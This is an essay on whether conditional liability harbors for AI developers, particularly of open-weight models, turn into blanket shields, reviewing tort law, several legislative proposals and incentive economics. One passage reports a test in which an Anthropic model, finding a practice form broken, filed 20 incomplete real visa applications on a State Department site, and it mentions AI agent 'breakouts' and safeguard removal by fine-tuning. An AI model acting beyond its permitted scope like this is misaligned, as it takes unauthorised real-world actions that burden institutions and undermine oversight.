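# Do conditional liability harbors for AI developers become blanket shields?

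## What a conditional liability harbor is, and why open-weight models complicate it

A conditional liability harbor is a rule that limits a developer's exposure to civil lawsuits over an artificial intelligence (AI) model if the developer meets stated conditions. The usual conditions are testing the model for dangerous capabilities before release and publishing the results. Supporters say the public gets testing and disclosure it might otherwise not get, and in exchange the developer gets some legal certainty. Critics expect the conditions to weaken while the protection stays, until the harbor becomes a blanket shield that in practice covers nearly every developer and nearly every harm, regardless of how much care anyone took. They worry most about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and so let anyone download, run and modify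 the model.

In AI policy, "safe harbor" also refers to largely unrelated rules that protect outside researchers who probe models for flaws. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of an AI accountability report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, mentions both kinds. Few of the people who sent the agency comments discussed safe harbors. Of those who did, a number wanted protection for researchers, while some doubted that companies whose AI systems cause harm should be protected.

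### Suing a developer today

In the United States, a person harmed through an AI model would normally sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets injured people recover money from whoever wronged them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan finds that negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. To win, the plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

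Duty means that the developer owed the plaintiff care. People generally owe a duty of care when their activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but courts limit this rule, especially when the harm came through someone else's misconduct. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses. A duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm exists only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no negligence claim against a careless developer. Duty is already in dispute in the AI cases. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

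Breach means the developer fell short of reasonable care. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week to release a model ahead of Google. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps. A jury would ordinarily resolve that dispute. A harbor resolves some or all of it in advance by defining what counts as enough testing.

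Causation is hard to prove because the plaintiff must tie the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. Someone who proves that a company skipped a round of testing must also show that the testing would have changed something, for example by leading the company to hold the model back or add a safeguard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that the opacity of AI models may make this hard to show. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In failure-to-warn cases, for instance, many judges let a jury presume that the plaintiff would have heeded a proper warning. Damages, the last element, are the plaintiff's loss measured in money.

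Plaintiffs are bringing a number of such claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits in San Francisco that week, including a negligence claim over the death of a 15-year-old.

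Under strict liability, the plaintiff must still show that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, but need not prove breach, so care is no defense. It applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. Whether an AI model is a "product" remains open, since no state's courts have clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Courts have also generally declined to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. Ramakrishnan thinks this restraint is right in cases of misuse, and gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice goes on to empty somebody's crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer liable for that theft because its model taught well.

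Strict liability and negligence also differ when damages could bankrupt the company. Suppose a company worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. The cautious way carries a 1 percent chance of a trillion dollars in damage, and the more profitable way carries a 1 percent chance of five trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything if either disaster happens, so it may as well choose the more profitable way. Under negligence, the extra caution might persuade a jury that the company was careful, so it is worth the lost profit. The example assumes a coldly rational company and a jury that can recognize the better precaution, but it shows that negligence already rewards care. A harbor adds certainty about which precautions will be rewarded.

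### What following the rules is worth

By default, a developer's compliance with an industry standard or a government regulation is evidence of care but not conclusive proof of it. A developer that has complied will want the court to treat that as conclusive.

The classic statement that industry custom does not settle what counts as reasonable care comes from a shipping case, *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale came up off the New Jersey coast and two of the barges sank. The government broadcast weather predictions twice a day, but the tugs had no working radio receivers. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and the masters who testified had all received that morning's forecast or its equivalent. Hand held the tugs liable even though only one line in the trade supplied receivers. He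 wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable prudence, but that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting cheap and useful devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required".

The usual reference for government rules is section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses, but compliance is only a factor for the jury to consider and doesn't rule out a defect. A court may, however, treat compliance as conclusive under the commentary if the standard is recent, addresses the very point in dispute, and came out of a full, fair and expert process. Compliance counts for little or nothing if the manufacturer gave the regulator false information or withheld necessary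 information.

States differ in how they treat evidence that a manufacturer complied with industry and government safety standards. In Pennsylvania, Mundy (2023), announcing the judgment of the state's Supreme Court, concluded that such evidence remains inadmissible in strict products liability cases. A developer that offers one model across the country therefore cannot be sure how much its testing record will help it in court, whereas a harbor would settle that in advance.

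### From full immunity to a presumption of care

How high a value depends on the form of the harbor, and a single lawsuit is enough to show the range.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model in March. It has tested the model for hacking ability and posted the results, which is all the harbor's conditions require. In November an attacker removes the model's safeguards and uses it to break into the control system of a cold-storage warehouse. The refrigeration fails and $3 million of food spoils. The warehouse owner sues the developer and has an expert ready to testify that the tests were shallow and that another week of testing would have exposed the danger.

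Without a harbor, the owner must persuade a jury that each element of negligence is more likely true than not. The developer offers its test record as evidence of care, the expert challenges it, and the jury decides who is right.

Full immunity is the other extreme. The developer shows that the statute covers both its class of company and the type of suit. The judge then dismisses the case, probably before either side has handed over any documents. If a legislature attaches conditions to an immunity, it starts to resemble the next form. The main difference is then how early the case ends.

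An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Here the developer must prove that it ran the required tests and published the results. Under some bills it could do so by producing a certificate from a certifier, a private body authorized to decide whether a developer or model meets the conditions. The owner may dispute whether the tests took place or whether the published results were honest. But if the developer proves that it met the conditions, the owner loses even if the expert is right that the tests were poor, because the conditions replace the jury's judgment about whether the developer took enough care.

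The mildest form is a rebuttable presumption of due care. Once the developer shows it met the conditions, the court assumes it was careful until the owner brings evidence to the contrary. The owner's expert provides that evidence, so the case goes on, and the jury may still find for the owner.

This last form, a presumption of due care, may change less than its name suggests, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It matters most when the plaintiff has little evidence beyond the injury itself. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the malfunction alone should be enough to get the case to a jury. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it was careful. A presumption of due care has the opposite effect, and if a statute also set a high standard for rebutting it, such as "clear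 and convincing" evidence, it could come close to an affirmative defense in practice. The presumption does nothing by itself against a strict liability claim, which does not depend on whether the developer was careful.

### The day of release and the day of injury

In the example, eight months pass between release and injury, so a statute has to specify the date on which the developer must have met the conditions.

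Suppose that in July independent researchers publish a cheap method for bringing out hacking skills that the March tests missed. Under a release-date test, the developer is still protected from liability for the November attack because it met the harbor's conditions in March. Under an injury-date test, the court considers the circumstances in November, when the developer had known about the problem for four months, or should have.

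Ordinary negligence law includes some of both. A jury judges the decision to release by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, but a manufacturer can also have a duty to warn of dangers discovered after sale. In the tug case, Hand considered what equipment a prudent owner would have had aboard for that voyage, regardless of when the owner had acquired the tugs. But the owner still had the tugs and could have put a radio on either of them the week before the voyage.

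A company that runs its model on its own servers is much like the tug owner. In July it can retrain the model, block the new method or suspend suspicious accounts, so it can still act to meet an injury-date test. The developer in the example gave up that control in March. It can publish a warning, post a safer version and take down its own download page, but it can't change the copies already in circulation. If an injury-date test required the model itself to still pass, the developer could lose its protection because of facts it can no longer change. A release-date test leaves the warehouse owner with the risk of anything people discover later. An intermediate rule would judge the developer in November by whether it took the steps still available to it after July, which are few for open weights.

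### What is different about open weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having no undo button, because anyone can copy and share the files indefinitely. Anyone can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, and a person with modest technical skill can use this to remove the developer's safeguards. Users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards without noticing, and standard evaluations often miss the change. License terms are a weak substitute for control. The paper cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the license prohibited it.

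A developer that releases a model's weights also can no longer monitor or restrict how people use it. A company that offers access only through its own website or programming interface can log what users ask, watch for attempts to get around the safeguards, and cut people off. Ramakrishnan calls these protections decidedly imperfect but substantial. But open release has benefits. Much of the research into how models work internally requires the weights, and open models keep a few large companies from holding all the advanced capability.

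Developers who publish model weights have reason to fear lawsuits. Nobody can reverse the release, and a jury may judge it years later, after the harm has made the danger look obvious. A general-purpose model also has a very wide range of foreseeable misuses, which makes the risk hard to insure. Plaintiffs are likely to sue the developer because the person who misused the model may be anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay damages. In the warehouse example, the attacker is in effect all three, so the developer is the only identifiable party with money.

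Open-weight models complicate a harbor for the same reasons they make it hard for victims to get paid. Many people harmed through AI systems cannot tell that an AI system was involved, as NTIA noted, let alone prove it. With an open-weight model, the warehouse owner must also show which model the attacker used, and no company holds a log of the session. The attacker may have used a copy modified by a stranger, which makes it harder to establish whose carelessness caused the damage. Strict products liability may not help, even in states that come to treat models as products, because it generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution and many developers give their weights away. Ramakrishnan concludes from the missing logs that developers have some reason to prefer open release, even though it is riskier, because victims will find it harder to trace the harm back to them. Under negligence,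 a jury can hold the riskier choice against the developer, which partly offsets that incentive. A harbor that covers the choice removes the offset, and if the attacker cannot pay either, the owner bears the loss.

The objection that harbors become blanket shields combines four independent claims. The first is that testing and disclosure conditions turn into box-checking, so developers technically comply without being careful. The second is that tests at release cannot reveal what people will later get an open model to do, so the protection covers dangers nobody had measured. The third is that the conditions, or the bodies that check them, will be captured by the industry. The fourth is that a protected developer has less reason to make its models tamper-resistant, with safeguards that survive other people's attempts to remove them.

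## The case for trading legal protection for testing and disclosure

Supporters of harbors start from much the same facts as the critics. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a jury may judge its release years later. Supporters conclude that the law should settle in advance what a careful developer has to do, and that the public should get something in return. Three American proposals differ over what the public should get. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, wanted testing of open models before release. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wanted continuing oversight of the leading companies. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming wants disclosure.

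### A certificate for open models

In March 2024, Public Knowledge proposed a harbor in its comments to NTIA on open-weight models. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, first point out that courts have generally let software developers disclaim liability in their licenses, while the maker of a power tool or a toy usually cannot escape responsibility for foreseeable defects that way. The licenses for Windows and much free software contain such disclaimers. Garcia and colleagues think AI developers should bear more responsibility than other software developers do, because a faulty model may end up steering a car or advising on a diagnosis.

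Open models make that harder, since a loose community tests, modifies and improves them, and it is unclear who should answer for the result. The proposed solution is a voluntary certificate. A developer would submit its model for testing before release, much as carmakers and drug companies have to meet safety standards. If the model passed, the law would treat the developer as having met its duty of care, and the model would fall under lenient liability rules like those for traditional software. A developer that released a model without a certificate would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms.

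In the warehouse example, an uncertified developer would owe the owner $3 million if a break-in of that kind was reasonably foreseeable, no matter how careful the developer had been. A certified developer would have a complete defense to a negligence claim. The rule for uncertified models is harsher than current law, under which the owner would probably have to prove negligence. The proposal therefore encourages certification partly by increasing the liability of developers who go without it.

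Garcia and colleagues would offer this deal only to developers of open models, because outsiders can examine those models for bias and security flaws. They consider that scrutiny a public benefit that the law should reward, and they think companies that keep their models closed to capture more of the commercial value should carry more responsibility.

They add that certification "would likely require periodic review and renewal", and point to the monitoring of medicines after approval. The comparison is imperfect, because a regulator can have a dangerous medicine taken off the shelves, but refusing to renew a model's certificate does not stop downloaded copies from running. Renewal could still decide who pays for later harm. Garcia and colleagues do not say how often renewal would happen, or whether a lapse would expose the developer to claims over copies downloaded earlier.

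### Private certifiers for the leading companies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a harbor for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, whether or not they publish the weights.

A legislature would pass a statute allowing the government to authorize as many private certifiers as it saw fit, and these would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer could opt in to one certifier's oversight or remain subject to ordinary tort law. The certifier would check that participating developers met a heightened standard of care. Ball's examples of what a governance system might encourage include defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), monitoring for illicit requests, and giving the government models to test before release. In return for meeting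 the standard, a developer would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, and it could be revoked. A California bill, SB 813, has a similar design.

Ball's harbor is narrower than immunity for everything a model does. It does not affect civil rights and consumer protection statutes, and because it concerns misuse, it would not obviously cover a model that malfunctions on its own. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the parents would say that the product malfunctioned. The company might well reply that the child had misused it, and a court would have to decide which was true.

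Ball wants certifiers to examine the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, so a certificate would not depend on one round of tests on a single release date. He argues that the model is a poor unit for regulation because developers now adjust their models' weights almost weekly. Legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics also become outdated quickly. Many of those in use in 2025 failed to cover the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main training run.

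The harbor would suit open-weight developers less well. Ball concedes in a footnote that they often cannot monitor use and cannot guarantee some of the other safeguards, and he says it is unclear how to resolve this. He thinks the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks in 2025, though that could change, and he would leave the decision to the new governance system. The certifiers, or the government above them, would therefore have to decide whether open developers can qualify with fewer safeguards. Allowing this would make the harbor easiest to enter for the one kind of release that nobody can reverse, while excluding open developers altogether would give closed companies an advantage.

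Developers will also join a voluntary scheme only if it costs them no more than they stand to lose in court. Suppose a developer expects people to cause $40 million of harm by misusing its models, and expects to pay for a quarter of that through the courts (a liability strength of 0.25). Full protection would save it $10 million plus some legal fees. In exchange, it would accept a testing program that cost $8 million but not one that cost $15 million, even if the more expensive program prevented $20 million of harm. With open weights, victims struggle to trace harm to a particular model, so liability strength may be well below 0.25, in which case a harbor would lead to very little testing. Public Knowledge's proposal would partly fix this, because strict liability for uncertified models would raise liability strength. Under Ball's proposal, developers would compare the protection offered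 with current law.

### The RISE Act

Lummis's bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), offers developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. A developer qualifies by publishing documents and keeping them current. The bill does not involve a certifier or require a model to pass any test.

The immunity covers "errors" by an AI product that a learned professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, uses to serve a client. The professional must hold a license or similar authorization, owe the client a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. An error can be a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, or a failure to do something the product is presented as able to do. The immunity therefore covers foreseeable mistakes, the usual subject of a negligence suit.

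Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card, a technical document that describes the training data sources, evaluation methods and results, intended uses, limitations and measures against errors. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. The developer must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's first message), any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

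Developers have 30 days to make a required update after deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Missing the deadline ends the immunity only if the failure to update proximately causes harm after the deadline has passed. Suppose a company learns on May 1 that its medical model confuses two drugs with similar names. If it says nothing and a patient receives the wrong drug on June 20 because the doctor had no warning, the company loses its immunity. If the same thing happens on May 20, the company is still within the 30 days and keeps its immunity, unless its silence was reckless.

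This partly settles whether to judge a developer as of the day of release or the day of injury. The developer has to keep its documents accurate after release, which an open-weight developer can do as easily as any other because it only has to edit a web page. But the bill does not require the developer to look for new failures, because the time limit starts when the developer itself discovers one.

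The immunity does not cover reckless or willful misconduct, state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or claims over conduct outside professional use. Where a developer is immune, the federal rule overrides state law, so a patient could not avoid it by suing under a more generous state's rules. The warehouse owner could still sue, because the burglar is not a learned professional serving a client. The bill therefore gives open-weight developers no protection from the lawsuits they have most reason to fear, those over misuse by strangers.

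Senator Lummis said in a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" because developers must disclose their specifications and professionals remain responsible for their advice. This is a fair description of the bill's reach, since consumers who use a chatbot directly keep all their rights, as do the victims of hackers. But the immunity is much broader within professional practice. A developer that was careless but not reckless, and had made the required disclosures, would owe an injured patient nothing. The patient could still sue the doctor, but that suit would probably fail too if the doctor had used the tool with reasonable care and had no way to spot the error.

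Lummis introduced the bill on June 12, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a supporter would have to reintroduce it.

### Developers cannot police strangers

The argument for harbors that applies most to open models starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Garcia and colleagues argue that for some misuses of a general-purpose tool, it "is simply not viable" to make developers or deployers responsible for prevention. They compare AI models with email, which also has dangerous uses, and argue that making the provider responsible for all of them would restrict many harmless users. They would instead have the law pursue the people who do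 the harm.

They also distinguish between dual-purpose and general-purpose tools. An AI system built to patch software vulnerabilities is dual-purpose because it needs nearly the same abilities as one built to exploit them. Its developer presumably knows about computer security and can design with the danger in mind. A general-purpose language model that is good at writing malicious code has that ability because it is good at language in general, and its developer has no single danger to design around.

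This advice is little help to the warehouse owner, because the attacker has vanished. A better version of the argument is that the law should concentrate on what an open-weight developer did before release, because the decision to release is the last thing the developer fully controls. A harbor with serious pre-release conditions does this. The argument works well against strict liability, which would hold the developer liable for harm it could have prevented only by keeping the model closed. It works less well against negligence, since a jury already considers what precautions were reasonable. The developer also gave up its control voluntarily, and a court may think that choosing an irreversible form of release is itself one of the decisions that needed care.

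### Uncertainty and the small developer

Garcia and colleagues write that legal ambiguity disproportionately threatens those with limited resources, while large firms can manage the uncertainty or even turn it to their advantage. A university group that can't easily predict what a jury in another state will consider adequate testing may decide not to publish its model. A large company can set money aside for lawsuits and release its model anyway. If open models are a check on the power of a few companies, as their supporters believe, then legal uncertainty weakens that check more than it hurts the companies. Lummis's office makes a related complaint that differing state liability standards discourage investment in AI for professionals.

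This argument establishes a need for clear rules. A harbor is one way to supply them, but its conditions cost money too, and a $1 million testing bill is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but prohibitive for a university group. Under Public Knowledge's proposal, a group that could not pay for certification would face strict liability, leaving it worse off than it is today. Garcia and colleagues recognize the general problem and recommend that regulators scale their demands to the developer's size and computing power, and to whether the work is commercial. But scaled conditions raise a difficulty specific to open models, because a small developer's model can spread as far as a large one's, and the harm a stranger does with it does not depend on the developer's size.

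### Slow courts and technical questions

Hand decided the tugboat case in 1932, four years after the barges sank. The delay did little harm because a radio receiver was still recognizably the same device, but AI changes faster. Ball estimated in 2025 that a capability available only at high cost would become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that pace, the cost would fall ten-thousandfold in four years, and hobbyists could be running an equally capable model at home by the time a court ruled on the safeguards that suited the expensive one. Ball does not expect a conventional government regulator to keep up either, so he favors several private certifiers, which could try different standards and revise them faster.

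Courts also decide one dispute at a time, usually with a judge and jury who have no training in the subject. In the warehouse case, they would hear conflicting testimony from each side's hired experts and then have to decide whether another week of testing would have exposed the model's hacking ability. A specialist body could answer that kind of question once and tell all developers the answer before they released anything.

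How much work a harbor would save the courts depends on how the legislature writes it. Under the RISE Act, a judge or jury might still have to decide whether a model card was as rigorous as those of industry peers, whether a redacted passage was unrelated to safety, and whether a late update caused the injury. None of these questions is easy for a layperson. A certificate from a private body would leave the court less to decide, but the court would have to trust the certifier. Ordinary tort law already lets courts rely on expertise to some extent, since under the *Restatement* a court can treat compliance with a sufficiently good safety regulation as conclusive. Good official standards would therefore help courts with these questions even if no legislature passed a harbor.

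### Information that no law compels

Developers know a lot about their models that outsiders do not, and without a legal duty to disclose it, they choose what to reveal. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to reveal less, since plaintiffs may use anything it publishes about a known weakness as evidence against it. A harbor reverses that incentive by making disclosure a condition of protection. The model specification in the RISE Act is the best example, because it covers rating guides and hidden instructions that a company might otherwise keep confidential. Illinois's SB 3444, a state bill, also offers protection in exchange for published documents. Ball adds that antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to exchange safety information directly, and that a certifier could pass it between them.

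Lawsuits also bring out information. A plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a harbor that ends cases sooner will prevent some of that. Disclosure under a harbor is available to every user before harm occurs, whereas information from a lawsuit is produced afterward and may stay under seal. However, the company writes the harbor disclosure itself, while in a lawsuit it does not choose the questions.

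In November 2026 the White House took up a form of this argument. In October, President Trump's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, had issued a statement making it a national security obligation for AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents, though without specifying penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which cites Axios. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration's "embrace of legal liability" as a means of enforcing AI safety. The task force was more lenient at its November 12 meeting, where it urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's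 *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

Accounts differ on which companies this would help. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), reports that an administration statement connected the fear of legal consequences with critical infrastructure providers, including banks and energy companies, and treated incident reporting by AI developers as a separate item. But a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), cites an anonymous official as saying the relief was meant to encourage AI companies to report. The Reuters account is the safer one to rely on, because the statement is on the record and the think tank's newsletter also describes the relief as being for companies affected by AI-driven attacks.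 If that account is right, a company that was hacked would get leniency, but the developer of the model used in the attack might not.

Either way, the accounts describe relief from regulators, which differs from a harbor. An agency can decide not to fine or sue a company, but that decision cannot dismiss a private person's lawsuit. If the warehouse owner reported the November break-in, a federal agency might overlook the weak security that let the attacker in. The owner could still sue the developer for the $3 million, and the customers whose food spoiled could still sue the owner.

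The episode does show that officials believe legal fear suppresses reporting. The anonymous official told reporters that old standards for regulatory action might be having a chilling effect. The companies' own conduct offers mixed evidence for this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported this to the government itself, a month before the task force recommended any leniency. But The Express Tribune notes that OpenAI and other companies often revealed breakouts by their AI agents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Either a promise of protection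 or a penalty for late reporting might have brought those disclosures forward.

Supporters can cite a precedent in cybersecurity. A 2015 federal law gives companies that share information about digital threats legal protection for defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules, and the industry regards the law as central to its common defense. But a liability harbor would go considerably further than protecting companies that watch for attacks, because it would protect a developer from claims over harm its own product had contributed to.

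The argument that a harbor yields information also weakens as the law requires more disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills on frontier AI, as of early December, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. It also reports that the White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If Congress passes one of these bills, the developers it covers will have to undergo evaluation whether or not they get anything in return. Supporters of a harbor would then need to show that it produces testing or disclosure beyond what the law requires, or from smaller developers that the new law doesn't cover.

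## The case that protection outlasts the care it was meant to reward

Opponents of harbors mostly want the same testing and disclosure that supporters want, but they object to granting liability protection in return. In their view, the threat of a lawsuit leads developers to take many precautions that no statute lists, and a harbor removes that threat in exchange for the few precautions it lists.

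Weil and Arnold (2025) made this argument in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft report about frontier AI in California. They supported the draft's recommendations for transparency and outside evaluation, but not as a reason to take away people's right to sue. They wrote that granting a harbor for such light-touch measures would be historically unusual and would greatly reduce companies' incentives to take precautions that the law does not expressly require. They give no history of earlier harbors to support the historical claim, but the claim about incentives follows from how a complete defense works.

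In the warehouse example, suppose an engineer proposes in February to spend $1 million removing working attack code from the model's training data. Under negligence law, the company's lawyers have a reason to agree, since the change makes a break-in less likely and would impress a jury if one happened anyway. Under a harbor that requires only a hacking test and published results, the company wins the suit whether or not it removes the code, so spending the million dollars adds no legal protection.

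Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, similarly argues that companies under detailed regulation have a reason to meet the requirements but little reason to exceed them, whereas companies that pay for harm have a reason to look for dangers the regulator missed. Customers also provide some discipline because they can leave a company whose product hurts them, but the warehouse owner was never a customer and has no such leverage.

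Weil and Arnold argue that insurance would not fill the gap. A company that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to buy liability insurance. If a state makes it buy a policy anyway, the price will no longer reflect the danger, because the insurer won't have to pay for much of the harm.

### Certified products and willful ignorance

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that resembles Ball's proposal, extends the argument to businesses that use a developer's product. The version the staff examined protected against nearly all injury and property claims involving a certified model, except those for intentional misconduct. (The bill's author then agreed to reduce this to a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers.) The staff predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which a certified developer would have little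 economic reason to keep looking for new risks or to do more than certification required. In their view, SB 813 set a ceiling for developers' conduct, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a floor.

The staff's main example is a company that buys a certified self-driving application for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff added that businesses buying certified products would have an incentive not to examine them at all, since knowing about a danger might later make their conduct look intentional.

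This is a strong argument against that version of the bill, but some of it depends on the drafting. Ball's proposal and the RISE Act both withhold protection from reckless conduct, which could well include ignoring a known and serious defect. The California bill also required the certificate to be valid on the day of the injury, and certifiers could withdraw it, so developers kept some reason to pay attention after release. The point about unlisted precautions still holds under these provisions, because a company can skip a useful precaution without being reckless.

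In the same analysis, the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs and so have a stake in lawsuits, argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety practices. They said a developer that met a certifier's meaningful standards can tell the jury so, but an injured person shouldn't lose the case because of inadequate standards. On this view, a harbor changes the outcome only when the standards are too weak to persuade a jury.

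Supporters can reply that juries make mistakes, and that a developer may follow excellent standards and still lose. States also differ in whether they let a jury hear evidence of compliance. But a legislature could fix that inconsistency by making the evidence admissible everywhere, without making it conclusive.

### How the four claims fit together

The incentive argument is closest to the claim about box-checking. Box-checking can happen even when developers are honest and the regulator is capable, because no legislature, however well-meaning, can list every useful precaution in advance. The claim about tamper resistance applies the same reasoning to one precaution. That claim holds only if the conditions omit tamper resistance, or if nobody can measure it well enough to enforce a requirement.

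Release-time evaluation can miss later dangers even if the developer conscientiously runs every known test and the certifier has not been captured. People could still find new ways to bring out dangerous abilities a year later, and a harbor that protects the developer based on the release date would cover those abilities too.

Capture mainly makes the other problems worse. If the industry controls the list, it can keep expensive precautions off it and replace hard tests with easy ones. Capture also explains why conditions might weaken over time, which the incentive argument alone does not. Even without capture, a short list written in good faith could leave out too much.

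### The economics of rules and lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their risks and how to reduce them. It can also be cheaper to administer, since courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably not be sued. Shavell concluded that society should often use both, and that complying with the rules should not automatically excuse a company from liability. If it did, companies that ought to take more care would do only what the rules require.

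Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But a model could cause more damage than its developer can pay for, and victims may never trace the harm to the developer, which favors regulation. Shavell's analysis therefore supports requiring tests while leaving people free to sue. Supporters of harbors might accept this but answer that no legislature has been willing to require the tests, so a harbor should be compared with liability alone.

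Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on curiosity or clear writing, which the test does not measure. When a job includes important tasks that nobody can measure, a large reward for the measurable ones can do more harm than good, and a flat salary may be better.

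A statute can refer to the score from a hacking evaluation, but a senior engineer's decision to delay a release because something seems wrong produces no score. A harbor could weaken that kind of care. Preparing for the listed tests may leave the safety team less time for it, and the company may value it less because it no longer affects any lawsuit.

### A worked example

To illustrate the effect on lawsuits, suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm to other people, for an expected harm of $10 million. The developer can buy two precautions for $1 million each. One is a test that the harbor lists, which cuts the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, preventing $2 million of expected harm. The other is a safeguard that the harbor does not list, such as tamper resistance, which cuts it by 0.3 points, preventing $3 million. Both prevent more harm than they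 cost.

The developer cares only about its own money. Its decision depends on liability strength (L), the share of the harm it causes that it expects to pay for through the courts when there is no harbor. The test costs $1 million and saves the developer $2 million times L, so it covers its cost only if L is at least one half. The safeguard also costs $1 million but saves $3 million times L, so L must be at least one third to cover the cost.

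The harbor requires only the test and gives complete protection in return. The developer will join if L is above 0.1, because running the test then costs less than the liability it escapes. Once protected, it has no reason to buy the safeguard.

| Liability strength (L) | What the developer buys without a harbor | Risk without a harbor | Risk with a harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Nothing | 1% | 1%, because nobody opts in |
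| 0.1 to one third | Nothing | 1% | 0.8% |
| One third to one half | The safeguard | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Above one half | The test and the safeguard | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The harbor raises the risk from 0.5 to 0.8 percent at L = 1 and lowers it from 1 to 0.8 percent at L = 0.25. At L = 0.05, nobody opts in. The harbor lowers risk only when L is between 0.1 and one third, so we should expect this harbor to help if the courts are weak but not useless, and to do harm if they are fairly effective.

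Victims can lose money even when the harbor makes a disaster less likely. If L is 0.25 and there is no harbor, the developer would pay $2.5 million of the $10 million in expected harm, leaving victims with $7.5 million. With the harbor, expected harm falls to $8 million, but victims bear all of it. The harbor leaves victims better off as a group only if L is below 0.2.

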